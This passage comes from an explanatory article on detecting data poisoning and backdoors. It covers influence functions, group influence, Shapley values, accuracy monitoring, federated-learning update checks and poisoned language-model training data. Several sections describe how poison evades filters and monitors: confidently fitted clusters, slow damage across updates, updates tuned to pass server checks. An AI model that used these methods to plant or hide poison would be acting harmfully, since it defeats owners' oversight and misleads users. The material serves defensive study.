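But a corrected label is weak evidence that the owner has found the poison. In the example, the 1,600 rejected clean samples together added at least 80 to the target's margin, so rejecting them would correct the label even if all the poison stayed in the data. A similar effect may have contributed to targeted RONI's 40% on the exploit predictor, where the defence also badly damaged the model.

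### Influence functions

An owner can estimate a sample's effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that calculates how the model would change if one sample counted very slightly more. The influence of a training sample z on the loss at a target t is

influence = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the sample's loss, meaning how that loss changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇L(t) is the gradient of the target's loss. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Removing the sample changes the target's loss by approximately −influence / n, where n is the number of training samples.

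For example, a model might have a single weight and 1,000 training samples. If the gradients are 2 for the target and 3 for the sample, and H is 0.5, the influence is −2 × 3 / 0.5 = −12. Removing the sample would raise the target's loss by about 12 / 1,000 = 0.012, so the sample pushes the model toward the label the owner used to calculate that loss. If that is the wrong label the model gave the target, the sample may be poisoned.

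The owner calculates the part of the formula containing t and H only once, then multiplies it by each sample's gradient. This takes one pass over the data instead of thousands of training runs. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining on handwritten digits. The two matched closely for a simple linear model, and their correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training.

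They also reversed the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the most influential emails first. The defender didn't know a target, so influence was measured as each email's effect on its own loss. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss. However, random label errors are easier to find than coordinated poison, because the errors don't reinforce each other.

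Some targeted attacks need only one poisoned sample. Koh and Liang altered a single picture among 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, which flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test pictures they targeted. Removing that picture would undo the attack, so a defender who knows the target has a good chance of finding it by testing samples one at a time.

Influence functions approximate the result of removing one sample, so they don't solve the problem of joint effects. Koh and Liang pointed out that the method relies on the model not changing too much, and they left the effect of larger groups as an open question.

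### From single samples to groups

The simplest estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this estimate in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using linear classifiers for five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related samples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, then removed each group and retrained. The sums ranked the groups in nearly the same order as their actual effects, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of those effects.

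Their formula for removing m identical copies of one sample shows why:

group effect ≈ sum of the influences / (1 − m × c)

The data resist changes to the model in the direction of that sample, and c is roughly the share of this resistance that one copy provides. If 25 copies provide 3% each, the denominator is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and removing them all has four times the effect that the sum predicts. Removing only one changes little because the other copies still hold the model in place. The sum's error is largest when few other samples lie in the same direction, as when poison instances share a feature that is rare in clean data.

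For groups of different samples, the sum can even have the wrong sign. Koh, Ang and colleagues constructed artificial cases where this happened, but they didn't see it in their real datasets and couldn't fully explain why not.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term for how samples in a group affect each other's influence. This term is negligible for one sample but grows with the square of the group's share of the data. When they removed half of the training data from a linear digit classifier, the new estimates correlated with the true effects over 55% better than the plain sums did. For deep neural networks, neither method gave good estimates.

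With both methods, owners also have to choose which group to test. A training set of 10,000 samples contains about 6 × 10⁷⁴ different groups of 25, so owners can test only groups they have reason to suspect, such as all the samples from one contributor. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates how groups affect image generators, also starts from groups the user has defined, such as all the pictures in one artistic style. Testing by contributor works against an attacker who plants all the poison through one account, but not against one who divides it among many.

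*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) searches for a small set of label changes that would flip a chosen prediction. In one example, relabelling two training images of the digit 0 as 4 makes the classifier classify another 0 as a 4. This measures how easy the prediction is to attack, but doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned the training data.

### Poison that the model fits too well

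A defender could also look for groups of poisoned samples by ranking all the samples by their influence on the target, hoping the poison ranks highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this can fail even when the poison is obvious. They trained networks on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing influence methods they tried consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential samples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

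This happens because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model fits the sample better. In a simple two-class model, the gradient is proportional to one minus the model's confidence in the sample's label. This factor is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.0001 at 99.99%, so the more confidently fitted sample has a thousand times less influence if everything else is equal. The zeros were easy to learn, and training on each one helped the networks fit the others, so the networks became extremely confident about them. Clustered poison gets past the training loss detector for the same reason.

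Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters, and compared the target's gradient with each sample's at several points during training. The poison's effect is easier to see early in training, because the network has not yet fitted it. With this correction, the top five samples were consistently zeros. They report that across attacks on images, text and speech, the method often found all the poison without flagging any clean data.

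Comparing gradient directions handles joint effects better than the group formulas do, because the defender doesn't have to choose a group first. The 25 poison instances in the earlier example all push the target the same way, and the comparison can detect this even if removing any one of them changes nothing. But clean samples may also resemble the target, and an attacker can try to make the poison's gradients less similar to the target's. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who optimised the poison to evade their method, and they report that the method still worked.

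They also removed the need to know in advance which prediction is wrong. The owner supplies a list of inputs they care about, and the method looks for any input that an unusually large number of training samples strongly influence. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) could help the owner draw up this list. It predicts which inputs are easy to attack from how the model trains on clean data, and finds that inputs the model is highly confident about tend to be harder to attack.

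### Data-valuation scores

Data valuation, which researchers developed partly to pay people for their data, offers another way to credit joint effects. The best-known score is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A sample's Shapley value is how much adding it improves or worsens the result, averaged over all possible orders of adding the training samples one at a time.

In the example with 25 poison instances, the label flips when the 21st one arrives. Each instance is equally likely to be the 21st, so each gets 1/25 of the credit for the flip. Removing the instances one at a time from the full set would have given each a score of zero. The Shapley value can therefore detect a joint effect that RONI misses.

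It also takes much more computation. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of samples, and even approximations may need many training runs. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) notes that valuing a few groups is much faster than valuing every sample. It compares treating each group as a single unit with adding up its members' values. Adding them up is fairer to contributors but again requires the slow calculation of individual values.

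A Shapley value also depends on the test used to measure the result. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) shows that a sample's value can change considerably with the choice of performance measure. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) finds that values also depend on the test data, and that adding noise to this data pushed them towards zero. For a defender, the main concern is whether the test includes the target. If it measures only overall performance, a collectively inconspicuous set of poison instances has almost no effect to divide among its members, so their scores will probably be close to zero.

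### Tracing and removing poison

Recent studies mostly use influence scores after someone has noticed an attack. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single picture that the network gets wrong. Li, Li and colleagues found that plain influence scores flag far too many clean samples, so they measure how the scores change when the picture is altered. The network's owner blurs, rotates or recolours the picture, gives it a random label and recalculates the scores. The poison's influence should drop sharply almost every time, because the altered picture no longer matches what the network learned from the poison. The influence of clean samples changes less consistently.

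Li and colleagues tested this against three attacks on each of two image datasets. After the owner removed the flagged samples and retrained, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three of the six when the owner used plain influence scores.

The new method still discards a lot of clean data. In one test on CIFAR-10, an almost invisible pattern served as the trigger and 500 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned. Plain influence scores and the new method both found all 500, but only 2.9% of the pictures flagged by influence scores were poisoned, compared with 13.3% for the new method. The owner would have thrown away about 16,700 clean pictures using influence scores and 3,300 using the new method.

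The results on Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single target, are harder to interpret. The method found only 97 of the 500 poison instances on CIFAR-10 (19%), yet removing the pictures it flagged stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 81% of the poison instead left the attack fully effective, so the 97 instances were enough to carry it out. This fits the earlier finding by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman that a few effective samples cause most of the effect. But the flagged pictures also included about 2,800 clean ones, and some of these may have supported the target's wrong label too. Li and colleagues didn't test removing the 97 instances alone.

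Starting from the misclassified picture also mattered. When the method started from a known poison instance instead, it found 8% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and the attack still worked. Poison instances in this attack all affect the target but may have little effect on each other.

Influence scores have been less precise on language models. *f-INE* (2025), which allows for random variation between training runs, tested a model trained on instructions that an attacker had altered to make the model more negative about Joe Biden. The 20% of instructions with the highest scores contained just over 60% of the poisoned ones, compared with 44% for an earlier influence method. An owner who read only that highest-scoring fifth would miss more than a third of the poisoned instructions.

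Some defences therefore use influence only to produce a shortlist. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which protects models that summarise text, calculates each training sample's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It keeps the top 20%, and a second filter examines their content. The method relies on poison having an unusually large effect on the model. This is reasonable for an attack that changes summaries in general, but StingRay's poison instances have little individual effect on clean inputs, so they might not make the shortlist.

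*TraceGuard* compared several measurements of each sample with an estimate of the sample's influence on the attack. No single measurement tracked that influence equally well for every attack, which is another reason to combine signals.

Computing and storage requirements still make influence hard to estimate for the largest models. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), most fast approximations of influence either don't scale to modern language models or need more storage than a typical academic budget allows. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) also lists scale and complex training procedures as open problems, although it found influence functions effective at detecting mislabelled data.

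Once owners have a list of suspects, they can try machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen samples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) found that several unlearning methods restored a model's accuracy after an attacker changed some of the labels, but it assumed that the owner knew exactly which samples were poisoned. Li and colleagues instead used their own imperfect lists of suspects. Methods that push the model away from the flagged samples or delete the weights associated with them stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy, because many of the flagged samples were clean. Further training without the flagged samples worked about as well as full retraining and took much less computation.

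## Monitoring the performance of the trained model

An owner who finds nothing suspicious in the training data can still look for damage in the trained model. They measure its accuracy or F1 score on a holdout set and investigate if the score is too far below a baseline, the score they would expect from a clean model. This takes far less work than testing samples one at a time because it needs only one pass through the holdout set, and most owners measure performance anyway.

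Vassilev and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring only against indiscriminate attacks. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and do not list monitoring among the remedies. Instead, they suggest controlling access to the training data, sanitizing it, recording where it came from, and using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one sample can affect the model but may lower its accuracy. For backdoors, they suggest methods that examine the data or the inside of the model.

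This advice fits the typical attack of each kind. But a targeted attack can also cause a lot of collateral damage, so whether an owner notices the attack depends on how small a drop in performance they can measure.

### How large a drop the owner can see

Accuracy on a holdout set is an estimate from a limited sample. If a model is right on a share p of all inputs, its accuracy on n randomly chosen test inputs has a typical random error, or standard error, of

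standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The image classifier that Suciu and colleagues attacked was 78% accurate before the attack. On 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points. An attack that makes the classifier get just one more of these pictures wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice given that standard error. If the target isn't among the test pictures, such an attack doesn't change the measured accuracy at all.

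StingRay did more damage than that. Its PDR (the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's) was 0.97 on this classifier, a drop of about 2.3 percentage points. This drop is more than five standard errors and means about 230 extra errors in 10,000 pictures, at most one of them on the target. Anyone who knew that a clean model would score 78% had good reason to investigate.

The attack on the malware detector lowered the F1 score by only about one point, which made it much harder to detect. Recall is measured only on the malicious apps in a holdout set, and with 500 of them, a recall of 94% has a standard error of 1.1 points. To reduce that error to a third of a point, the owner would need about 5,000 malicious test apps, nearly as many as in the whole Drebin dataset.

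The owner also has to choose how far accuracy must fall to trigger an alarm. With a threshold two standard errors below the baseline, a clean model sets off the alarm about 2.3% of the time. At three standard errors, the rate falls to about 0.1%, but the image classifier can then lose 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 120 pictures in 10,000, before an alarm becomes more likely than not.

Testing the clean and the poisoned model on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult picture then counts against both. Suppose the poisoned model gets 634 pictures wrong that the clean one gets right, and the clean one gets 400 wrong that the poisoned one gets right. The poisoned model then makes 234 more errors, with a standard error of about √(634 + 400) ≈ 32. If the owner tested each model on a separate set of 10,000 pictures, the standard error would be about 60.

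### The missing baseline

These calculations assume that the owner knows what a clean model would have scored. Usually they have trained only the poisoned model on the current data, and training a clean one for comparison requires clean data, which they may not have. In practice they compare the model's accuracy with that of last year's model or with published results for similar models. Either can differ by two points for reasons other than poisoning, and an accuracy of 75.7% doesn't look suspicious by itself.

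One clean model is also only a rough baseline. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and uses the samples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4 points, so StingRay's drop of 2.3 points would not be unusual. Using more test pictures doesn't remove this variation, because the models themselves differ. Averaging ten clean runs would give a better baseline but require ten times as much training, and the suspect model would still be a single run.

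*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes an early clean-label attack on image classifiers trained from scratch. The team targeted one picture of a bird and trained 72 networks with no poison, 72 with 0.5% of the training pictures poisoned, and 72 with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on held-out pictures levelled off at about 80% in all three groups, and the accuracy curves were indistinguishable throughout training.

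By contrast, the network's loss on the target bird differed clearly between the groups. The unpoisoned networks classified the bird correctly, nearly all of those with 5% poison classified it as a dog, and those with 0.5% were split. An owner who knew which picture to check could have noticed the attack at once.

Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect the poison from the accuracy curves. This is reasonable for an owner with one network. A researcher might still find a small effect by comparing the averages of two groups of 72 runs, because those averages would differ by chance by only about a sixth of the variation between single runs.

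In their other tests, overall accuracy fell noticeably only when 10% of the training set was poison. They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on data the customer uploads. With 0.5% poison, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy changed little. When they used the same method to lower overall accuracy instead, it added only a few percentage points of error. They suggest that the error rose so little because the poison had to affect too many inputs at once.

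#### A comparison with seven clean models

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, tested whether poisoned models stand out from the normal variation between clean ones. They studied world models, learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. A robot's controller can use these predictions to choose what to do. In their attack, somebody trains a world model with a backdoor and publishes it for others to download. The attacker controls the training instead of planting data, but anyone who downloads the model has the same problem as an owner who suspects poisoning.

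The team compared four backdoored models with seven clean ones on measures such as how accurately they predicted the next image. Three of the backdoored models fell within the normal variation on every measure, and one clearly stood out. As a group, the backdoored models were slightly worse, with a median one-step prediction error of 0.00226 compared with 0.00201 for the clean ones, but a victim has only one model to judge. Their predictions also drifted slightly further from the truth over several steps, but only someone with a matched clean model for comparison could use this difference.

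Four models are too few to estimate reliably how often such an attack escapes notice. Three out of four escaping would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Seven clean models are also a coarse baseline. If a victim rejects any model that scores worse than all seven on some measure, a new clean model has a one in eight chance of being rejected on that measure alone. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 clean models.

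The backdoor's effect on performance without the trigger varied a lot between tasks. In a task where the controller pushes an object across a surface, the success rate fell from 90% to 82%. Over 50 trials, the standard error would be about four points, so a victim could easily miss this drop. For a simulated four-legged robot, however, the average score fell from 697 to 519, a PDR of 0.74. Riaño and colleagues accurately describe the backdoored models as close to clean ones on most tasks, but the robot's score would look bad to anyone who knew the normal score.

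### Watching individual inputs

Since the target's own prediction shows the attack clearly, an owner might keep a watch list of important inputs and check the labels the model gives them after each training run. Some inputs are much easier to attack than others, which could help the owner choose which inputs to include.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* measured these differences on CIFAR-10, using gradient matching (a clean-label attack) with 1% poison. The targets were 100 pictures of planes. For each picture, the attacker tried all nine wrong labels, with eight training runs per label. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every run, while 17% worked in less than 40% of runs.

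To predict which targets are vulnerable, the study trained 100 clean networks and recorded each network's label for every test picture after each of 40 passes through the data. A picture's stability score is the share of its 4,000 labels that were correct. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane pictures with the highest scores, compared with 94% on the 50 with the lowest.

A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace this score. In one comparison, the networks averaged more than 99.8% confidence on both groups of pictures, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of attempts with the stable pictures and 91% with the less stable ones. The owner therefore has to save predictions throughout training. If they don't know the correct labels, they can use the share of the most common label instead, which gives similar results for the stable pictures.

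The effect of stability also depends on the amount of poison. For pictures of dogs, which are easy targets, stability made almost no difference with 1% poison. With 0.1%, attacks succeeded 26% of the time on the most stable pictures and 66% on the least stable.

The score is less useful than the contrast between extremes suggests. In a random sample of 200 plane pictures, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it reached −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score did not consistently predict success, and in one test attacks worked better on the most stable pictures than on the least stable. The study attributes this to the small number of training pictures per class, which made the networks' predictions erratic. Part of the contrast on CIFAR-10 may come from pictures that clean networks already misclassify, since an attacker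 needs little or no poison for those.

There is a further difficulty with using the score for a watch list. The most vulnerable inputs are the ones whose labels change between clean runs anyway, so a wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. One picture of a car had a stability score of 0.68, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time. Clean networks were wrong about it 32% of the time, so a wrong label is only about three times as likely after an attack as without one. Another car had a score of 0.9988, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. A wrong label there is about 185 times as likely after an attack. (Both ratios are rough, because the scores include early passes, when networks make more mistakes.)

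An owner might therefore learn the most from monitoring stable inputs, even though attacks on them are less likely to succeed. For vulnerable inputs, the study suggests manual inspection, comparing several models' predictions, or using training methods that guarantee a limited amount of poison can't change a prediction.

### Damage confined to a group

Poisoning attacks can also target a group of similar inputs, rather than a single input or all inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) studies attackers who want a model to fail on one group and work normally elsewhere. It measures the increase in error inside the group, called target damage, and outside it, called collateral damage. Some tests define groups by known attributes, such as education, race and gender, while others use a clustering algorithm to divide the data into 100 groups with similar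 internal features.

Most of their attacks were dirty-label, meaning they added samples from the group with a wrong label. In one experiment with a large network on CIFAR-10, they added as many poisoned samples as the group had genuine training samples. For the five worst-hit groups, this averaged about 181 samples, or 0.7% of the training set. Accuracy in these groups fell by an average of 61.6 points, and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points.

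In a test set of 10,000 pictures, such a group would have about 72 members, and the attack would cause about 45 extra errors among them. This would lower overall accuracy by 0.45 points, little more than one standard error for a network that is 86% accurate. The collateral damage would add about 130 errors among the other pictures, so a check of overall accuracy would be more likely to detect it than the intended damage. However, some of the collateral damage may just be variation between training runs. In one test on film reviews, accuracy outside the attacked groups rose slightly.

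#### Accuracy by group

An owner can look for such attacks by measuring accuracy separately for each group. Accuracy drops much more inside an attacked group than overall, but each group has fewer test samples, and more groups mean more chances of a false alarm. The table shows this for 10,000 test pictures, a clean accuracy of 86% and a baseline that the owner knows exactly. The last column assumes that the attacked pictures are all in one group, or in a few groups if the groups are very small.

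| Groups | Pictures in each | Average false alarms per check, at two standard errors | Drop needed for an alarm, if a clean model is to have a 5% chance of any false alarm | Drop caused by the attack above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 points | 0.45 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 11 points | 45 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23 | 42 points | 62 points |

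Even ten groups, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10, would be enough to detect this attack. With 1,000 groups, the margin is smaller again, because each group has only ten pictures, too few to estimate its accuracy well.

A weaker attack could escape every row of the table. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the groups with a different network from the one they attacked, target damage in the five worst-hit groups fell to about 16 points. These groups were also smaller, with about 48 members per 10,000 test pictures, so the attack would cause only seven or eight extra errors. An owner who watched the right group would see a drop of about three standard errors, but that isn't enough for an alarm if they watch 200 other groups just as closely.

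The owner doesn't know which of many possible groups the attacker has targeted. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an online article that visualises such attacks, uses the Adult dataset, in which a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Combinations of up to three attributes produced 4,338 groups of people below that income. An owner who checked them all at two standard errors could expect about 100 false alarms each time.

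They would also need a separate baseline for each group. In 1,602 of the 4,338 groups, the clean model was already wrong about at least half of the members, so a high error rate isn't suspicious by itself.

An owner could save effort by concentrating on vulnerable groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that groups in this dataset differ widely in how vulnerable they are, even to strong attacks. In an example from the online article, the clean model classified two groups perfectly: people who had never married, and divorced people in craft and repair jobs. The attack needed 1,490 poison instances to make the model misclassify half of the first group and 281 to make it misclassify half of the second.

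In artificial data with two features, the easiest groups to attack were often at the edge of a cluster, where the attacker could move the decision boundary past them without affecting many other points. Groups in the middle were harder to attack because the surrounding data kept the boundary from moving. The easiest attacks are therefore often the hardest to detect from overall accuracy, because they affect the fewest other points.

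Owners who check their models for fairness may already have some of the figures they need to detect poisoning. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on the Adult dataset, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. With 35 such women in the holdout set, that drop would be about three standard errors. This is enough to raise an alarm if the owner monitors a few groups chosen in advance, but not if they monitor thousands.

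Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no purely automatic defence can protect a model from attacks on groups if the model decides each group's label only from the training samples in that group. If an attacker adds enough wrongly labelled samples to a small group, nothing in the training data shows which labels are genuine. With n training samples and k groups, n/k poisoned samples are enough, or 250 for 25,000 samples in 100 groups. Real networks don't fit this description exactly, and none of the groups in the experiments fell to zero accuracy.

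The proof doesn't apply if the owner has outside information, such as the diverse validation set with carefully checked labels that Jagielski and colleagues suggest. Monitoring by group requires this kind of holdout set, which has to come from a more reliable source than the training data.

The owner's response to an alarm can also strengthen an attack. A common remedy for poor accuracy in a small group is to identify samples that seem to belong to minorities and give them more weight in training. Dumitras and coauthors found that methods that do this without group labels can't distinguish genuine minority samples from poison, so they give more weight to both. In one case, this raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

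### Models that keep learning

Many models keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors for attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. The previous version is a convenient baseline for checking each update, but an attacker can evade this check by doing damage slowly. If each update lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison looks suspicious, yet accuracy is three points lower after 30 updates. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, until the inputs have changed so much that the comparison is no longer fair.

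#### Checking each contribution

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, participants train it on their own data, and the server averages the model updates they send back. The server can't inspect the training samples, so it has to check the updates instead.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies two checks that a server could add. The first compares the model's accuracy after applying one participant's update alone with its accuracy after applying everyone else's. The second measures how far each update lies from all the others and flags a participant whose distances are unusual. Both checks need a threshold, and a strict one will also reject honest participants, because their updates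 vary with their data and training.

The team tested the checks on a classifier for pictures of clothing. One of ten participants was malicious and wanted the shared model to label a particular sandal as a sneaker. The simplest version of the attack succeeded, and the shared model still became accurate overall, so testing only that model would not have exposed the attack. But the attacker's update always failed the accuracy check, even though the server tolerated a 10-point drop in accuracy. A second version, designed to pass both checks, passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. A third version kept the update's accuracy close to the shared model's, and the update's distances from other updates resembled the distances between honest participants' updates.

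A tolerance of 10 points is generous. The standard error on the 10,000 test pictures was only about 0.3 points, so a server could set a much stricter limit if honest updates were similar enough. They probably were in this experiment, because the participants' data all came from the same distribution. Real participants can differ much more, so the server then has to tolerate larger differences. A stricter limit might have stopped the second version of the attack more often, but probably not the third.

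All three versions manipulated the update itself, which an attacker who can only plant data cannot do. Bhagoji and colleagues also added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the target to the malicious participant's training data. This did not change the shared model's label for the target, because averaging with the other participants' updates diluted the malicious participant's update.

#### Damage in a single step

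Monitoring a model that keeps learning is useful only if the owner can react before the damage becomes serious. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an indiscriminate attack that leaves almost no time to react. Over many updates, the attacker makes the model sensitive to one batch of data while keeping its accuracy nearly normal, so that accuracy collapses when that batch arrives.

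In their main example, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps and then went through 1,000 steps of quiet poisoning. The next step used a clean batch, yet it lowered the network's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, an ordinary poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The quiet phase was slightly visible in the network's accuracy, which fell by 1.3 points over those 1,000 steps, more than three standard errors on 10,000 test pictures. However, in another test, a single step on clean data changed accuracy by 0.7 points, so an owner who raised an alarm at a 1.3-point drop might get many false alarms.

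The largest collapse also required a powerful attacker. Pang and colleagues produced it while limiting the size of the poisoned updates, a restriction they introduce for federated learning, where the attacker controls updates directly. When the attacker could make only small changes to the training pictures, the final step lowered accuracy by at most about 11 points across several versions of the simulated attack. In the version with the 11-point drop, accuracy had already fallen from 83.4% to 80.2% during the quiet phase, which gave the owner a better chance of noticing. The attacker could also alter every picture in each batch during that phase, which few real attackers could do.

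#### Holding back updates and rolling back

An owner can protect users from a sudden collapse in accuracy by applying each update to a copy of the model first and replacing the live model only if the copy's accuracy is still acceptable. In the example above, the copy's accuracy would have fallen to 27.66% while users kept the version with 82.09%.

Testing every step would take a lot of computation. The quiet phase used 1,000 batches of 100 pictures, so testing each step on 10,000 pictures would require 10 million predictions to learn from 100,000 samples. The owner could test after every 100 steps instead, but the live model would then lag further behind the data.

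If a bad update has already gone live, the owner can restore the service quickly by rolling back to a saved version, but the version from just before the collapse is still sensitive to the same batch. Deleting that batch doesn't remove the poison, because the poison arrived during the 1,000 steps before it. The owner would have to return to a version from before the quiet phase and keep the later data out until they have checked it. The accuracy record is little help in finding where that phase began.

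Neither method stops a targeted attack that leaves accuracy unchanged. The copy passes its test, and the owner has no reason to roll back until someone reports the wrong prediction. The owner can then run the target through each saved version to find when its predicted label changed, and start the search for poison with the data that arrived shortly before the change.

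## Poisoned text in language model training

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller set, such as instructions paired with good responses, to turn it into a useful assistant. An attacker can add poisoned samples to either set.

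Both stealth criteria apply to language models as well as classifiers, but defenders use different checks. A defender can see that a picture of a dog labelled "fish" is wrong, but often has no single correct answer to compare a text sample with, because a prompt such as "write a poem about spring" has many acceptable responses. Defenders instead filter texts by fluency, content or another model's rating. To test whether the trained model has become worse, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

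### Measures of stealth

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers and found that researchers used "stealthiness" for several properties. Some meant that the poison was hard to detect, others that there was little of it. The review proposes separate measures, and the table shows how five of them relate to the two criteria.

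| Measure | What it captures | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Input stealthiness | How natural the poisoned text looks | Individual |
| Clean label | Whether a person would give the sample the same label | Individual |
| Clean performance | How well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs | Collective |
| Model stealthiness | How ordinary the trained model looks to a poisoning detector | Neither |
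| Poison rate | The poison's share of the training data | Affects both |

Clean performance is the poisoned model's average score on clean test inputs. Dividing it by a clean model's average gives the PDR. Fendley and colleagues allow several such scores for one attack, because a poisoned model might summarise text as well as before but with a new political slant.

Input stealthiness is also an average:

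input stealthiness = average of s(x) over the poisoned inputs

Here s(x) rates how natural the text x is on a scale from 0 to 1. Fendley and colleagues leave the choice of s open, since a text can be grammatical but not fluent, or fluent but nonsensical. The average can mislead a defender. If 80% of the poisoned texts are perfectly natural and 20% are gibberish, the score may be 0.8. A fluency filter would remove the gibberish, but the remaining 80% might be enough for the attack. The formula also uses poisoned test inputs, but a defender who filters training data needs the score for the poisoned training samples, which may look different.

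The clean-label measure counts the poisoned samples whose labels match a human's. Fendley and colleagues call it "human label disagreement", but as they define it, a higher count means more agreement. Researchers rarely collect these human labels. With images, they usually assume that a tiny change leaves the correct label the same. That assumption is less safe with text, where adding the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

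Neither of Suciu and colleagues' two criteria corresponds to model stealthiness. A model trained on natural-looking poisoned samples can score well on every benchmark and still show signs of poisoning in its internal features or behaviour.

### Filtering the text

ONION, the defence the reviewed papers tested most often, removes one word at a time and checks whether the text becomes more fluent. In "the film was cf wonderful", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more fluent, so "cf" is probably a trigger. Nearly all the attacks still worked against ONION. Some used whole natural sentences as triggers, and others used a sentence structure or writing style, so there was no single odd word to find. However, most of these papers propose new attacks, and a researcher whose attack fails against a standard filter is less likely to publish it.

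Other filters did better against some attacks. DeBITE, which removes words that correlate strongly with a label, was effective against clean-label poison with several trigger words. CUBE looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal features. It worked well when the trigger was a writing style, but had little effect on clean-label attacks.

Filters also work on cruder poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on known attacks. One looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data, and the other asks a language model to judge the samples. Both found every poisoned sample in a backdoor attack that used a made-up word as its trigger. The word filter flagged no clean samples. The language model flagged 6% of them, but these were bad responses without the trigger, so a developer might want to remove them anyway.

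They also tested two datasets from earlier work on apparently innocuous training data, this time telling the judge how the attack worked. The judge found all the poisoned samples in both and flagged at most 0.07% of the clean samples. The word filter, which had a clean version of the data for comparison, found all the poisoned samples in one dataset and none in the other.

Without such knowledge, a filter may find none of the poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of mathematics exercises. Three anomaly detectors for text and a language model that rated each example's quality in most cases found none of the 100. The poisoned examples stayed on the subject and contained nothing harmful, so a quality filter had no basis for rejecting them.

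### Benchmark scores

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested performance checks on medical language models. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service, titled *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

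NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data, or about one word in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark can easily miss false information that concerns only a few topics. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, five of them on a poisoned topic. A model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which a developer would probably attribute to chance.

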